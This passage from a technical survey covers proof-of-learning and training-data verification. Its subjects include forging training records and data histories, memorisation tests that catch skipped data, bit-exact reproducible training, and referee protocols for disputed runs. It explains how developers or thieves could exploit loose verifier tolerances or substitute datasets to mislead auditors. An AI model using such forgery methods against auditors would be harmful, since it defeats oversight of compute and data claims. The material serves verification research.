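In an ownership dispute, a thief who has the final weights could look for a new record that ends at those weights and consists entirely of genuine training steps. Re-execution can't expose such a record, so the scheme is safe only if finding one takes at least as much computation as the original training.

Fang and colleagues reduce this to the learning theory question of whether the final weights determine a unique training path. If they did, the thief would have to find the owner's path, which is practically impossible by the entropy argument. If many paths lead to the same weights, a thief who already knows those weights might find one of the paths easily. Many paths do lead to the same weights in some simple models, because there is a single best set of weights and everyone who trains for long enough reaches it. Neural networks have many good sets of weights, and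 nobody knows how much one set reveals about the paths that lead to it.

A thief who retrains the model won't arrive at the stolen weights by chance. When Fang and colleagues trained ResNet-20 repeatedly, changing only the random choices, the distance between the final weights of two runs was greater than the length of the weight vectors. They also tried several ways of steering training towards a known set of weights, and none produced a valid record with less computation than training requires. They believe no such method currently exists for neural networks, but acknowledge that experiments can't rule one out.

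They also worked out how unusual cheap records would be. Let E be the average cost of honest training and V the variance of that cost. The probability that honest training happens to produce a record costing less than a fraction c of the average is at most

V / ((1 − c)² E²)

For example, if the standard deviation is 5% of the average and the forger wants to halve the computation, the probability is at most 0.0025 / 0.25, or 1%. An honest trainer would need at least 109 runs for a two-in-three chance of getting such a record by luck. A forging method that saves this much computation would therefore keep producing records that honest training rarely produces. Fang and colleagues suggest that a verifier might exploit this, but the verifier couldn't tell from the formula what those records would look like.

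They conclude that nobody can prove a proof-of-learning check robust without a better understanding of optimization in deep learning. Researchers would have to explain how noise affects a training run, and what they can infer from the final weights about the path training took. Gaps in the understanding of noise had already made it possible to forge records with little computation, while the question about final weights had not led to a practical attack.

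The first gap is the more serious one for regulators. When a developer admits to having trained a model, no one else is claiming it, so precedence hardly matters. But the developer may still want to misstate the training data, even if doing so saves no computation.

### One model, more than one data history

A developer that trained a model could keep the genuine checkpoints but list different data in the record. In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) introduced the term forgeability for cases in which two datasets can account for the same model.

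Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?*, give a definition based on proof-of-learning records. Let U(W, B) be the weights after one training step that starts from W and uses batch B. A dataset D′ forges the original dataset if, for every step i, it contains a batch B′ for which

d(W_{i+1}, U(W_i, B′)) ≤ ε

Every recorded step can be reproduced with data from D′ to within an error of ε. This is possible because a training step uses the average gradient over a batch, and different batches can have nearly the same average, just as 2 and 6 have the same average as 3 and 5. A match is much harder to find for gradients, which have one entry for every weight, but a verifier with a loose tolerance accepts an approximate one.

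Membership inference tests estimate whether a model's training data included a particular example. Kong and colleagues found that an owner correctly accused of training on an example could respond with a passing record that omits it. This worked for at least 98.8% of the examples in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 87.8% of those in CIFAR-10. It did not work for outliers, examples unlike the rest of the data. A developer would therefore probably find it easier to deny using one ordinary news article among millions than something highly unusual.

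Whether a forged record passes again depends on the size of the tolerance. In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) compared the errors of honest re-runs on several kinds of network with the errors left by existing forgeries. The forgeries' errors were often several orders of magnitude larger, so a verifier who sets the tolerance near the honest error would catch them. Earlier work on forging had not tested this.

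Baluta and colleagues argued that a verifier should accept no error, because computer arithmetic is deterministic, and proved that existing forging methods can't produce an exact match. Suliman and colleagues agree that this rule works when the verifier has the original hardware and software, but consider it unrealistic in general. They also point out that the proof covers only existing methods. For some networks, infinitely many batches may have exactly the same gradient if the entries can be any real numbers. But a forger needs a batch that could be real data, such as pictures with pixel values between 0 and 255, and Suliman and colleagues conjecture that finding one is computationally infeasible even for quite simple models.

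More recent theory also suggests that forged data would be rare. Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, calculated how much of the space of possible examples could stand in for a given one. Under certain conditions on the model, the volume is bounded by a quantity that shrinks like

ε^((d−r)/2)

where ε is the permitted difference between gradients, d is the number of values in an example, and r is a smaller number that depends on the model. If d − r were 20 and ε were 0.01, this factor would be 10^−20. Dixit and colleagues infer that a forger would have to use highly atypical data, which an auditor could detect with statistical tests on the batches.

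This result and an apparently conflicting one from Thudi and colleagues can both be right. Thudi and colleagues proved that two datasets drawn from the same distribution become almost certain to forge each other as the batches grow, but they hold the tolerance fixed, while Dixit and colleagues shrink it. A verifier of large language models has reason to worry about Thudi and colleagues' result, because these models are trained on batches of millions of tokens. Showing that forgeries are detectable, and not just rare, also takes more evidence than the volume calculation provides, since a forger searches for suitable data instead of drawing it at random.

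The possibility of forgery weakens some claims more than others. If a developer swaps the data but keeps the checkpoints and batch sizes, the number of steps and tokens stays the same, so a claim that training took at least a certain amount of computation is largely unaffected. A claim that the developer used certain data is weaker, because a passing record shows only that those data could have produced the weights. A claim that the developer did not use certain data is weakest, because the verifier would have to rule out every other history that includes those data, and re-running the declared history doesn't do that.

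### Repairs and replacements

The proposed repairs address different parts of the problem, and several of them depend on who makes a choice and when.

| Repair | What it restores | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The verifier sets the checkpoint interval and tolerance | A forger can't choose settings that favour it | How large honest errors can be |
| The tolerance depends on the size of the update | The check rejects the false records known in 2022 | Whether new kinds would pass |
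| The verifier picks segments at random after receiving the record | The prover can't predict which segments must be genuine | Faults confined to a few segments |
| The prover publishes hashes of its data with the record | The prover can't invent data in answer to questions | Data invented before publication |
| The prover commits to its data before training | The prover can't choose data to fit finished weights | Training that the record omits |

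The last two repairs use the same hash functions but offer different protection. A prover that publishes hashes when it submits the record can prepare a false history during training or afterwards. A commitment made before training removes that opportunity, because the prover doesn't yet know which weights the data must account for. Fang and colleagues consider commitments a promising way to combine proof of learning with cryptography and suggest extending them to other parts of the record.

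Chang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification* that the weakness of schemes based on retraining "has not been fixed yet". They also reported defeating a scheme that replaces re-execution with a check of the checkpoints' statistics, because forged checkpoints can have the statistics it checks for.

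Their own scheme doesn't use the prover's data. The verifier takes a stretch of the recorded path and constructs synthetic data that would move the weights along it, then trains new models on that data and measures their accuracy on real test examples. A genuine path should yield useful synthetic data, because the weights learned from real examples along the way. In their experiments, the scheme withstood the attacks that had defeated earlier ones. But the verifier compares several claimants and accepts the one whose path yields the synthetic data that give the highest accuracy. That suits an ownership dispute, but a regulator examining one developer's run usually has no honest rival to compare it with.

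*PoLO* (2025) replaces re-execution with a chain of watermarks, which are patterns hidden in the weights. The verifier checks that each checkpoint contains a watermark derived from the previous part of the run, and that the model is accurate enough. Attacks on re-execution don't apply because the verifier re-runs nothing. This argument rests on the scheme's design, and *PoLO* does not claim to have defeated those attacks in experiments. Without re-execution, the verifier also loses the most direct evidence for a compute claim, which comes from repeating training steps that the prover says it ran.

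Xia and colleagues keep re-execution but require an exact match. Bit-exact training would remove the need for a tolerance and a model of noise, and would defeat the forging methods that Baluta and colleagues analysed. The verifier would still have to choose which steps to repeat, and an exact match would not rule out other data that could produce the same step.

Baker and colleagues treat that last problem separately. They use re-execution to test whether a declared program produces the declared results, and add constraints to test whether the declared history is the only plausible one. For example, a verifier could check that the gradients in a run are not nearly all alike, or that changing the data or the weights has the effect expected in real training. It could also require the data to arrive in a verifiably random order, so that the prover can't arrange the batches to suit a result it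 has already chosen.

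## Fixing the data and its order before training

Re-running a segment shows that the listed data could have produced the recorded weights, but other data might fit as well. In 2023, Choi and colleagues addressed this problem with a protocol for "proof of training data", which means showing a verifier which data produced a given set of weights. The dataset determines the order in which the model sees it, so a prover who swaps the data afterwards gets a different order that doesn't match the checkpoints.

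A compute claim depends on the data because the number of training tokens is the D in C = 6ND. If Meta had listed 15.6 trillion tokens but trained on only half of them, the formula would give twice the compute actually used. A record could also inflate the token count by listing invented text that never went through the model. Choi and colleagues point out that a valid proof of training data also proves training compute, since the amount of compute follows from the size of the dataset.

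Choi and colleagues' definition requires the verifier to accept an honest record with probability at least 1 − δ₁, and to reject a record that lists any dataset other than the one the prover used with probability at least 1 − δ₂. Both δ₁ and δ₂ must be far below one half, and the requirement must hold against any forger with feasible computing power. Choi and colleagues do not prove that their protocol meets this definition. They collected the kinds of false record known at the time, added some of their own, and looked for checks that would catch them.

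### Deriving the order from the data

Before training, the prover hashes every example in the dataset, joins the hashes, adds a number of its own choice and hashes the result to get a seed:

s = H(H(d_1) ∘ H(d_2) ∘ … ∘ H(d_a) ∘ s_rand)

Here H is the hash function, d_1 to d_a are the examples, ∘ means joining end to end, and s_rand is the prover's number. The prover feeds s into two public pseudorandom generators, programs that always turn the same seed into the same random-looking output. One produces the starting weights and the other produces the order of the examples. The prover trains in that order but leaves out the last examples, which become a validation set for the verifier's tests.

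The number s_rand has 32 bits, so a developer can repeat an experiment on the same data with about 4.3 billion different seeds. This gives the developer little control over the result, because it can only find a seed that produces a particular data order or set of starting weights by guessing and checking.

After training, the prover gives the transcript to the verifier, who recomputes the seed from the data, or from their hashes alone, and checks that it yields the recorded starting weights. This check is stricter than the one in the 2021 scheme, which tested only whether the starting weights looked random and left the prover some room to choose them. It also helps verify an upper limit on compute, because weights that come straight from the generator can't contain earlier training that the record omits.

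Changing one letter in one document changes the seed, which changes the data order and the starting weights. The seed therefore commits the prover to its data before training, which makes it much harder to prepare a second dataset that accounts for the same model.

A forger might still look for a seed with which honest training on false data would end near the weights it already has. Choi and colleagues argue informally that this is impractical for most neural networks. Swapping units within a layer, along with their connections, doesn't change what the network computes. Ten units have 3.6 million arrangements, and layers in large models have thousands of units. Each arrangement is a different set of weights, and training from random starting weights is equally likely to lead to any of them. If the arrangements are far apart, a forger would need an enormous number of complete training runs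 to reach the right one. Choi and colleagues don't settle when the arrangements are far apart, and the argument fails for simple models in which every run ends at the same weights.

The data must exist before training starts. A prover that receives its data in stages can make a new seed for each stage, provided each stage has too many examples to try every order. Choi and colleagues say that the protocol does not apply to reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own attempts at tasks, because nobody knows those data in advance. This limitation matters more now than when they wrote in 2023, because developers rely on reinforcement learning far more.

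### Testing what a checkpoint remembers

The verifier also has to find out whether the prover really trained in the prescribed order. Re-execution would settle this, but only for the segments the verifier can afford to repeat. Choi and colleagues found a cheaper sign. For a while after training on a text, a language model predicts it slightly better than comparable text that it has never seen. They measure this memorisation as

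M(d, W) = (average of L(d′, W) over the validation set) − L(d, W)

where L(d, W) is the loss on example d of a model with weights W, and each d′ is a validation example. If M is positive, the model predicts d better than it predicts unseen text. The change over segment i is

ΔM(d, i) = M(d, W_i) − M(d, W_{i−1})

For example, suppose the average validation loss falls from 3.30 to 3.29 during a segment, while the loss on one example falls from 3.31 to 3.15. M rises from −0.01 to 0.14, so ΔM is 0.15.

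A single example is weak evidence, so the verifier samples from the examples that the declared order assigns to the segment. It counts how many have a larger ΔM than the median for the whole dataset. If training did not follow the declared order, each example has an even chance of exceeding the median. In that case, 70 or more out of 100 examples would exceed it about once in 25,000 trials.

The test takes little compute because the verifier calculates losses without updating any weights. This takes about 2 FLOP per weight and token, compared with 6 for training, and the verifier needs only a sample of the examples. Choi and colleagues used 1% of each segment's examples. The verifier calculates four sets of losses of that size: the segment's examples before and after the segment, some validation examples, and some examples from the rest of the training data. Testing every segment therefore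 takes 4 × 1% × 1/3, or 1.3%, of the training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B this would be about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, or 21 hours on the GPUs Meta used for training. Sampling reduces only the computation, since the verifier still has to load every checkpoint it tests.

The same measurements indicate how much of the declared data the prover skipped. The verifier finds the value of ΔM that a tenth of the validation examples fall below. Few examples that the model trained on should fall below this mark, but skipped examples behave like validation examples, so about a tenth of them should. The verifier then calculates

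λ = (share of declared examples below the mark) / (share of validation examples below the mark)

which gives a rough upper limit on the fraction skipped. If 0.5% of the declared examples fall below the mark, compared with 10% of the validation examples, the prover skipped at most about 5%. A high λ doesn't prove that the prover skipped anything, so the verifier re-runs the segment to find out. The calculation assumes that the skipped examples are a random selection, and in some of the experiments λ came out below the true fraction.

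Before deciding which segments to re-run, the verifier also checks the validation loss for sudden jumps and compares how far the weights moved in neighbouring segments. It re-runs any segments that look suspicious, plus some chosen at random.

### What the tests caught

The main experiments used a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights, trained on 8.8 billion tokens of OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. Training took 18,000 steps, with a checkpoint every 1,000. Re-running one of the 18 segments would take 5.6% of the training compute, about four times as much as running the memorisation tests on all 18. Choi and colleagues also examined published checkpoints from three Pythia models with 70 million to 1 billion weights. The research group EleutherAI trained these models and released the exact order of their training data.

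In honest records, memorisation of a segment's data was highest at the checkpoint immediately after it and then faded. The false records gave mixed results:

| What the prover did | Memorisation tests (share of data sampled) | Distance between checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped 5%, 50% or 95% of the declared data | Noticed (1%) | Not reported |
| Added 50% more web text to one segment | Missed (1%) | Noticed |
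| Added 5% more data to one segment, all of it from GitHub | Missed (1%) | Noticed |
| Switched to a different training run partway through | Noticed (100%) | Noticed |

The smallest omission Choi and colleagues tried was 5%, and the test distinguished it from honest training. The test missed additions of up to 50% because a verifier can't measure the loss on text it doesn't know about. The added data moved the weights unusually far, and even a 5% addition did so when it came from GitHub, a code-sharing site. In the preprint of their paper, they report that re-running the segment exposed both kinds of addition, but they did not try smaller amounts.

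This matters for compute claims because skipping data makes a run look larger than it was, while adding undeclared data makes it look smaller. The lightweight test therefore supports a claim that training used at least a certain amount of compute much better than a claim that it used at most that amount. To check an upper limit, the verifier has to use distances and re-execution.

Random re-runs work best against large additions of data. Adding 50% to one of 18 segments hides less than 3% of the total compute. A prover that wants to hide much more must add data to many segments, and a few random re-runs will probably include one of them. Random re-runs are also necessary because if the prover adds data to every segment, all the distances rise together, so none stands out.

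Choi and colleagues could not rule out modest data additions confined to a few segments, small direct changes to the weights, misreported settings, or combinations of falsifications they had tested only separately. They say the protocol cannot yet detect copyright violations or backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave). These gaps are tolerable for a compute claim because a few copyrighted books add almost nothing to D.

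It is also unclear how well the memorisation test works at the scale of current models. The effect was clearer in larger Pythia models, and a sample of 0.1% was enough to show it in the model with 1 billion weights. But it weakened towards the end of training, when the learning rate is low. In the last checkpoints of the smallest model, the scores of trained and untrained examples largely overlapped. Image models may need a different version of the test because they are often trained on a small dataset for many passes.

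### Who gets to see the data

Choi and colleagues assume that the verifier may see the data, code and weights and can keep them secret. A 1% sample of the Llama data would contain 156 billion tokens. From a sample that size, a competitor could learn a good deal about how Meta selects and mixes its sources. If the sample includes personal data, handing it over may also break privacy law. The weights are even more sensitive, because anyone who copies the final checkpoint has the model.

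*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) proposes a public trust for training data. The trust would need to check that developers had not also trained on data of their own. It would already know its own dataset, but commercial developers might still refuse to reveal their transcripts. Encrypting the weights would not help much, because the trust would have to decrypt them to run the checks.

Shavit suggests giving the verifier only hashes. The verifier would use them to choose which parts of the record to examine, and the prover would load the matching data and weights onto a neutral cluster that both sides trust. The cluster would run the checks and report the results. In their preprint, Choi and colleagues add that such a cluster could be cut off from outside networks. Both sides would still have to agree on who builds and guards it, and it would need enough of the right hardware to re-run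 segments of a frontier training run.

The preprint suggests a way to reduce the work for a verifier that can't get that hardware. The prover re-runs a chosen segment on its own machines and saves checkpoints more often. The verifier then applies the whole protocol to this shorter record, and they repeat the process until the remaining segments are short enough for the verifier to re-run. This is an idea for future work, which the preprint does not test.

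### Newer ways to tie a run to its data

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) showed that the order of the training data leaves a trace in the finished model. Its test is meant to help a developer prove that somebody else's model derives from the developer's own. The test correlates the probability that the suspect model assigns to each of the developer's training examples with the example's position in the training order. Models remember later examples better, so a positive correlation suggests that the suspect model derives from that training run. If the developer shuffled its data at random, the test gives an exact probability that a correlation this strong would arise by chance.

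They tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models with 1 to 12 billion weights. In all but six cases, this probability was at most about 1 in 100 million. For comparison, they used two Pythia models with 6.9 billion weights each that EleutherAI had trained independently. The order of one model's data correlated clearly with that model's predictions and hardly at all with the other's.

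A verifier could use this test without intermediate checkpoints, and Choi and colleagues' seeded order would supply the random shuffle it needs. But the correlation shows only that the model's history includes the declared run, not how much other training took place, so it can't establish total compute.

Liu and Sharma fix the data during training instead of beforehand. At every update, their software records a hash of the whole batch and short hashes of every overlapping stretch of text of a set length. Anyone can later hash a passage and look it up to check whether the declared data contained it. The match has to be exact, so a reworded passage would not show up. They also limit the length of the training program so that a trainer can't hide data in the code.

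In Choi and colleagues' experiments, their test did not reliably detect added data. Re-running 1% of the updates detected it almost every time at the amounts known to corrupt a model. This result assumes that the prover can't tamper with the recording software. The prover can also choose each batch during training, which a seeded order would prevent.

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) comes closer to the seeded order. The trainer uses a Merkle root or something similar to commit to the examples and the starting weights, and also commits to a list of data sources, preprocessing code and rules on which data are allowed. In one version, a shared public seed determines the batches, so the verifier can work out which examples belong in each step. Cryptographic proofs replace re-execution and can keep the data secret. *ZKPROV* (2025) uses such proofs to show which dataset a model was trained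 on, regardless of how the training was performed. That could satisfy a regulator who cares where the data came from, but it doesn't provide a count of training steps from which to calculate compute.

### Signed bills of materials

A bill of materials is a manufacturer's list of the parts in a product. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) describes how software companies adopted the idea to list the components of a program, commonly in the standard formats SPDX or CycloneDX. An AI bill of materials, or AIBOM, also covers datasets and training. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) recommends that an AIBOM list hashes of dataset versions, preprocessing steps and sampling methods instead of the data, to identify the data without exposing them.

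If a developer signs the hash of a dataset and puts it in such a bill, the signature proves that someone with the developer's key vouched for that hash. Anyone who later receives the dataset can confirm that it is the same to the last byte. But the signature does not prove that the developer trained a model on the data, used all of it, or used nothing else.

The signature is stronger evidence if it comes from whoever ran the training. In *AIBoMGen*, Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026) built a platform that trains models for developers. The developer uploads a model, a dataset and settings but can't run code on the platform's machines. The platform trains the model, hashes the inputs and outputs, and signs a bill of materials that lists them along with the settings and software. Anyone can check the signature with the platform's public key. The platform acts as an outside witness,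 and Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest that a government consumer protection agency could back it.

Producing the bill took about 0.4 seconds per job, whether training lasted 13 seconds or nearly four minutes. These were small jobs on one machine with a consumer graphics card. Hashing takes longer for larger datasets, so this figure is a poor guide to the hashing time for a run on trillions of tokens, though hashing would still take far less computation than training.

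The main drawback is that developers have less freedom. The prototype accepts only classification and regression tasks in TensorFlow, a machine-learning framework, and doesn't allow custom training code. Few AI companies would train a frontier model that way. The platform also accepts deliberately corrupted data if the files have the right format, and anyone who stole its signing key could issue false bills.

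A bill with the model, the dataset and the number of passes contains most of what someone who trusts the platform needs to estimate the job's compute. If the developer uploaded an already trained model, however, the bill records a hash of that model but not the computation used to train it. Vandendriessche and colleagues leave linking the bills of successive models to future work, so for now the estimate covers only training on the platform.

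## Making training repeatable and settling disputes over mismatches

Even if a prover fixes the data, the data order and the settings before training, an honest re-run will usually give slightly different weights. The verifier can accept small differences, or the two parties can train in a way that gives identical weights every time. Producing identical weights takes more computation, but it allows a referee with very little computing power to settle a dispute over a long training run.

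### Why the order of addition matters

Computers do most training arithmetic in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of digits and rounds after every operation. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it gets 100.4 and rounds to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101:

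(100 + 0.4) + 0.4 → 100

100 + (0.4 + 0.4) → 101

Srivastava and colleagues give an example of adding 10.02, 13.162813186645508 and 0.2 in the formats that GPUs use. The sum is almost exactly halfway between two neighbouring 16-bit numbers, 23.375 and 23.390625. A computer that adds at 32 bits and then rounds to 16 gets 23.390625 if it adds the three in the order given, and 23.375 if it swaps the last two.

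Every entry in the product of two matrices is a sum, often of thousands of terms, and a GPU splits the work among thousands of threads running at once. GPU models have different numbers of processing units, so software divides the sums differently on each. Even on a single GPU, some programs add partial results in the order they arrive, which depends partly on memory delays. In a run on many GPUs, the GPUs also add up their gradients over a network, and the communication software may combine them in a different order each time.

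Using the same random seed doesn't prevent any of this, or even guarantee the same random numbers. Srivastava and colleagues gave five types of GPU the same seed in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning framework, and the lists of random integers matched only when they had at most 40,960 entries. With one more entry, an older GPU produced a different list. The researchers avoided this by joining shorter lists.

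### Tolerance or exact repetition

A verifier that allows some mismatch, as in the 2021 scheme, can check ordinary training on ordinary machines, but a forger can exploit the same allowance. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* describes a similar problem in checking the outputs of finished models, where an operator can hide unreported computation in the work it declares if auditors accept approximate matches.

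The alternative is to require bit-exact repetition, where an honest re-run gives the same weights down to the last binary digit. The verifier can then compare hashes. Software makes this difficult, because a single operation that adds numbers in an unpredictable order makes the whole run unrepeatable. An honest prover can also fail the check if the verifier has a different version of one library, so both sides have to record and preserve the entire software setup.

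### Fixing the order on one type of chip

If both parties have the same chips, they can choose kernels (small programs that run on a GPU) that always add numbers in the same order. Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026) measured the overhead of doing this in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, because the proofs they propose require bit-exact training. They trained a Llama model with 7 billion weights on eight Nvidia H100 GPUs, using fully sharded data parallelism to divide the weights among the GPUs.

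The extra time grew with the length of the text sequences. A training step took 1.6% longer with sequences of 2,048 tokens, 3.9% longer with 4,096, and 8.2% longer with 8,192. At the two longer lengths, most of the extra time came from calculating gradients for the attention layers, in which the model relates each token to others. Fixing the order of ordinary matrix multiplication added about 0.8%, and fixing the order of communication between the GPUs added almost nothing.

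If the same percentages applied to Llama 3.1 405B, its run of about 67 days would take one to five and a half days longer, a modest delay for a check that needs no error tolerance. But the percentages may not hold at that scale, because the measurement used eight GPUs and Meta used 16,384. Large runs typically also use tensor parallelism, which splits individual matrices between GPUs, so the GPUs must add their partial results at every layer.

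Peigné and colleagues found that the fast method for this addition within one server gave unrepeatable results for messages above 128 megabytes. They found two repeatable settings, which reduced communication bandwidth by 64% and 89%, and they consider the slower one unusable.

GPUs can communicate and calculate at the same time, so losing 64% of the bandwidth doesn't make training 64% slower. Peigné and colleagues suggest in one place that the loss could add 6 to 10% to the time for a step, and in another that the effect is probably small. They support the second view with a 100-megabyte message, which is too small for the problem to appear. They haven't measured the effect on a full training run. They propose writing a new kernel for this addition, which should be feasible because the number of GPUs and the message sizes stay the same throughout a run.

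### Getting the same result on different chips

A verifier may not have the same type of chip as the prover. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) presents a library called RepOps that gives identical results on different GPUs. Most of the researchers work at Gensyn, a company that wants to train models on a network of computers whose owners don't trust one another.

RepOps fixes the order of operations only where it can change the result. A GPU can calculate the entries of a matrix product in any order or all at once, because no entry depends on another. Within each entry, RepOps adds the terms one after another in a set order. This means the GPU can do less work in parallel, which matters most for small matrices because they have fewer entries to calculate at the same time.

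On an A100, an Nvidia data-centre GPU from 2020, training a Llama model with 1 billion weights took 67% longer with RepOps than with PyTorch's usual operators. On the smaller T4, it took 374% longer. RepOps currently works on one GPU at a time and only in 32-bit arithmetic, because GPUs follow the common standard more consistently for 32-bit numbers than for 16-bit ones.

Srivastava and colleagues let each GPU add numbers in any order, then correct the result. The prover and verifier both calculate at 64 bits and round to 32 after each layer. Differences between GPUs affect only the last few of the 64 bits, so rounding usually removes them. Sometimes, though, the two results fall on opposite sides of a halfway point. In decimal, for example, the prover might get 2.4999 and round to 2, while the verifier gets 2.5001 and rounds to 3. To prevent this, the prover logs which way it rounds, and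 the verifier rounds the same way, in this case down to 2.

Copying every rounding decision from the prover would cause new errors. If the prover gets 3.0001 and the verifier gets 2.9999, the prover rounds down to 3 and the verifier should round up to 3. Copying "down" would give the verifier 2. The prover therefore logs a direction only for results near a halfway point and marks the others "ignore".

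This method produced identical weights on three types of GPU. The verifier needed the log for only 20 to 25 corrections per training step, out of many millions of entries. With coarser rounding, to 27 bits or fewer, it needed none, which suggests that a much smaller log might be enough. But nobody yet knows how to predict which entries the verifier will need, so the prover has to store them all.

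| Method | Model | Hardware | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-order kernels (Peigné and colleagues) | Llama, 7 billion weights | Eight H100s | 1.6–8.2% |
| RepOps (Arun and colleagues) | DistilBERT, 66 million | T4; A100 | 258%; 312% |
| RepOps | Llama, 1 billion | T4; A100 | 374%; 67% |
| RepOps | Llama, 8 billion (LoRA fine-tuning) | A100 | 126% |
| Rounding logs (Srivastava and colleagues) | ResNet-50, 23 million | A40, Titan XP, RTX 2080 Ti | 17% for the prover, 29% for the verifier |
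| Rounding logs | GPT-2, 117 million (fine-tuning) | Same three types | 38% for the prover, 69% for the verifier |

These percentages leave out part of the overhead. Developers commonly train in 16-bit formats to save memory and computation, but the RepOps figures compare one 32-bit run with another. Srivastava and colleagues' method needs 64-bit arithmetic to produce 32-bit weights, and they list the extra time as a limitation.

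The rounding logs are also large. For GPT-2, the log for one step was about 20 megabytes after compression, and the 140-fold saving over the 2021 scheme is based on that figure. For ResNet-50 it was 96 megabytes, slightly more than the network's 23 million weights would take at 4 bytes each. The log grows with the amount of data in each step. GPT-2 processed 512 tokens per step, so its log took about 39 kilobytes per token. At that rate, a log for the 15.6 trillion tokens in Llama's training would take about 600 petabytes, even for a model as small as GPT-2. By comparison, the full set of Llama checkpoints, with optimizer averages, came to about 24 petabytes.

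Arun and colleagues also object that the differences between GPUs are not guaranteed to stay within the bits that rounding removes. A dishonest prover could choose some of its rounding directions to suit itself, but this gives it little influence over the model. In one comparison, training on different GPUs produced weights 1.1 apart, while shuffling the data differently produced weights 133 apart. A customer who would accept any order of the data therefore has little reason to worry about the rounding.

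Training can be repeated exactly across different chips, but tests so far have used only small models and no distributed training. A regulator that can get the same chips as the developer should therefore use them.

### Finding the operation where two runs part

Once honest runs match exactly, two parties with different final weights can find out which of them made a mistake without asking anyone to repeat the whole run. Arun and colleagues take the idea from earlier work by Canetti, Riva and Rothblum on delegating computation. Srivastava and colleagues use a similar procedure, which Teutsch and Reitwießner designed for blockchains. In its simplest form it works like this:

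1. Both parties train from the same starting weights, on the same data in the same order. After every step they hash the weights and the optimizer's averages, and each party commits to its hashes with a Merkle root.
2. The referee compares the roots. If they match, there is no dispute. If they differ, the referee asks both parties for their hash from the midpoint of the run, along with the other hashes needed to check it against the root.
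3. If the midpoint hashes match, the runs parted in the second half. If they differ, the runs had already parted in the first half. The referee keeps that half and asks for the hashes from its midpoint.
4. After enough rounds, a single step remains. The parties agree on the weights before it and disagree on the weights after it, so the referee repeats that step and sees who is wrong.

Suppose the run has one million steps and the parties' results first differ at step 700,000. Their hashes match at step 500,000, differ at 750,000 and match at 625,000, so 125,000 steps remain after three rounds. Twenty rounds always reduce a million steps to one, since 2^20 is 1,048,576. At 32 bytes per hash, the parties send the referee about 27 kilobytes in total during the search. A party that refuses to answer in time loses. The procedure also protects an honest prover from false accusations, because an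 accuser has to identify the step that went wrong.

Hashing after every step would take too long for a large model. Arun and colleagues took about 15 seconds on an ordinary processor to hash the weights and optimizer averages of a model with 8 billion weights. *Verde* therefore divides the run into, for example, 100 stretches and hashes only at the end of each. If there is a dispute, the parties re-run the first stretch on which they disagree, divide it into 100 shorter ones, and repeat. A dispute over a million steps then takes three rounds instead of 20, and each party re-runs 10,100 steps, or about 1% of the run. However, each party has to keep 100 checkpoints, which would take up a few terabytes for a model with 8 billion weights.

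Even one step may be too much for the referee, who might not have enough memory to load the model. A training step consists of many smaller operations, such as matrix multiplications, so in *Verde* each party also lists the operations in the disputed step with hashes of their inputs and outputs. The referee looks for the first entry that differs:

- If the parties list different operations, the referee checks which one belongs to the agreed model.
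- If they list different inputs, the referee asks for proof of where each input came from. It could be the agreed checkpoint or the output of an earlier operation.
- If they list the same operation and inputs but different outputs, the referee performs the operation.

Only the last case requires the referee to calculate anything, and that calculation takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model. The referee can also break a large matrix multiplication into pieces that need only a few dozen megabytes of memory.

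Settling disputes this way depends on at least one honest party repeating the work. The referee will accept an honest trainer's result, however many others are lying. If every trainer is dishonest, the referee will accept a false result, and if they all submit the same false result, there will be no dispute for it to settle.

The referee needs little computation, but the honest party has to repeat the whole run, which requires the developer's data. A verifier that re-runs only a sample of segments can still use the search to settle a disagreement about one of them, which takes 8 rounds for a segment of 200 steps. This would help a regulator, who may need to convince a court that the error was in the developer's record and not in the regulator's own calculation.

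### Paying strangers to train

*Verde* is meant for markets in which customers pay strangers to train models. The customer hires two or more trainers and can act as referee. Arun and colleagues say such a market would need many trainers who are unlikely to collude or to rent the same data centre. The trainers would also have to be paid for taking part in disputes as well as for training.

Some blockchain researchers want miners to train models instead of searching for hashes that begin with zeros. *Proof of Training* (Krzywiecki and Wechta, 2025) proposes doing this with a vote. A customer publishes a model and its data and splits the training into short stages. Several computers on the network train the same stage, and the customer decides how many must confirm the result.

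To stop computers from copying each other's answers, each has to show that it has a secret produced by the training. During a step, the computer calculates a loss for every example and normally keeps only the average. Here it hashes the individual losses together and commits to the hash. Someone who has only the weights before and after the step can't work out the losses without doing the training. Once enough votes have arrived, one of the computers reveals the secret so that everyone can check the commitments.

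Krzywiecki and Wechta argue that an attacker would need to control most of the network to force through a false result. Ten confirmations require ten times the computation, and everyone can see the data and the model. The scheme might suit a small company fine-tuning on public data, but no developer would train a commercial frontier model this way.

*Provably Secure Blockchain Protocols from Distributed Proof-of-Deep-Learning*, by Su, Larangeira and Tanaka, describes a system in which miners earn rewards for improving a model's accuracy and can build on one another's partly trained models. Each miner must first solve a small hash puzzle. The answer fixes the design and starting weights of any new model, so miners can't pick favourable ones. The security proof assumes that dishonest parties control less than half of the network.

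Accuracy is a poor measure of computation because it is hard to know in advance how much work a given accuracy will take, or whether anyone can reach it at all (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2024, *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security*). Su and colleagues also have verifiers check the training history, which is the part relevant to a compute claim.

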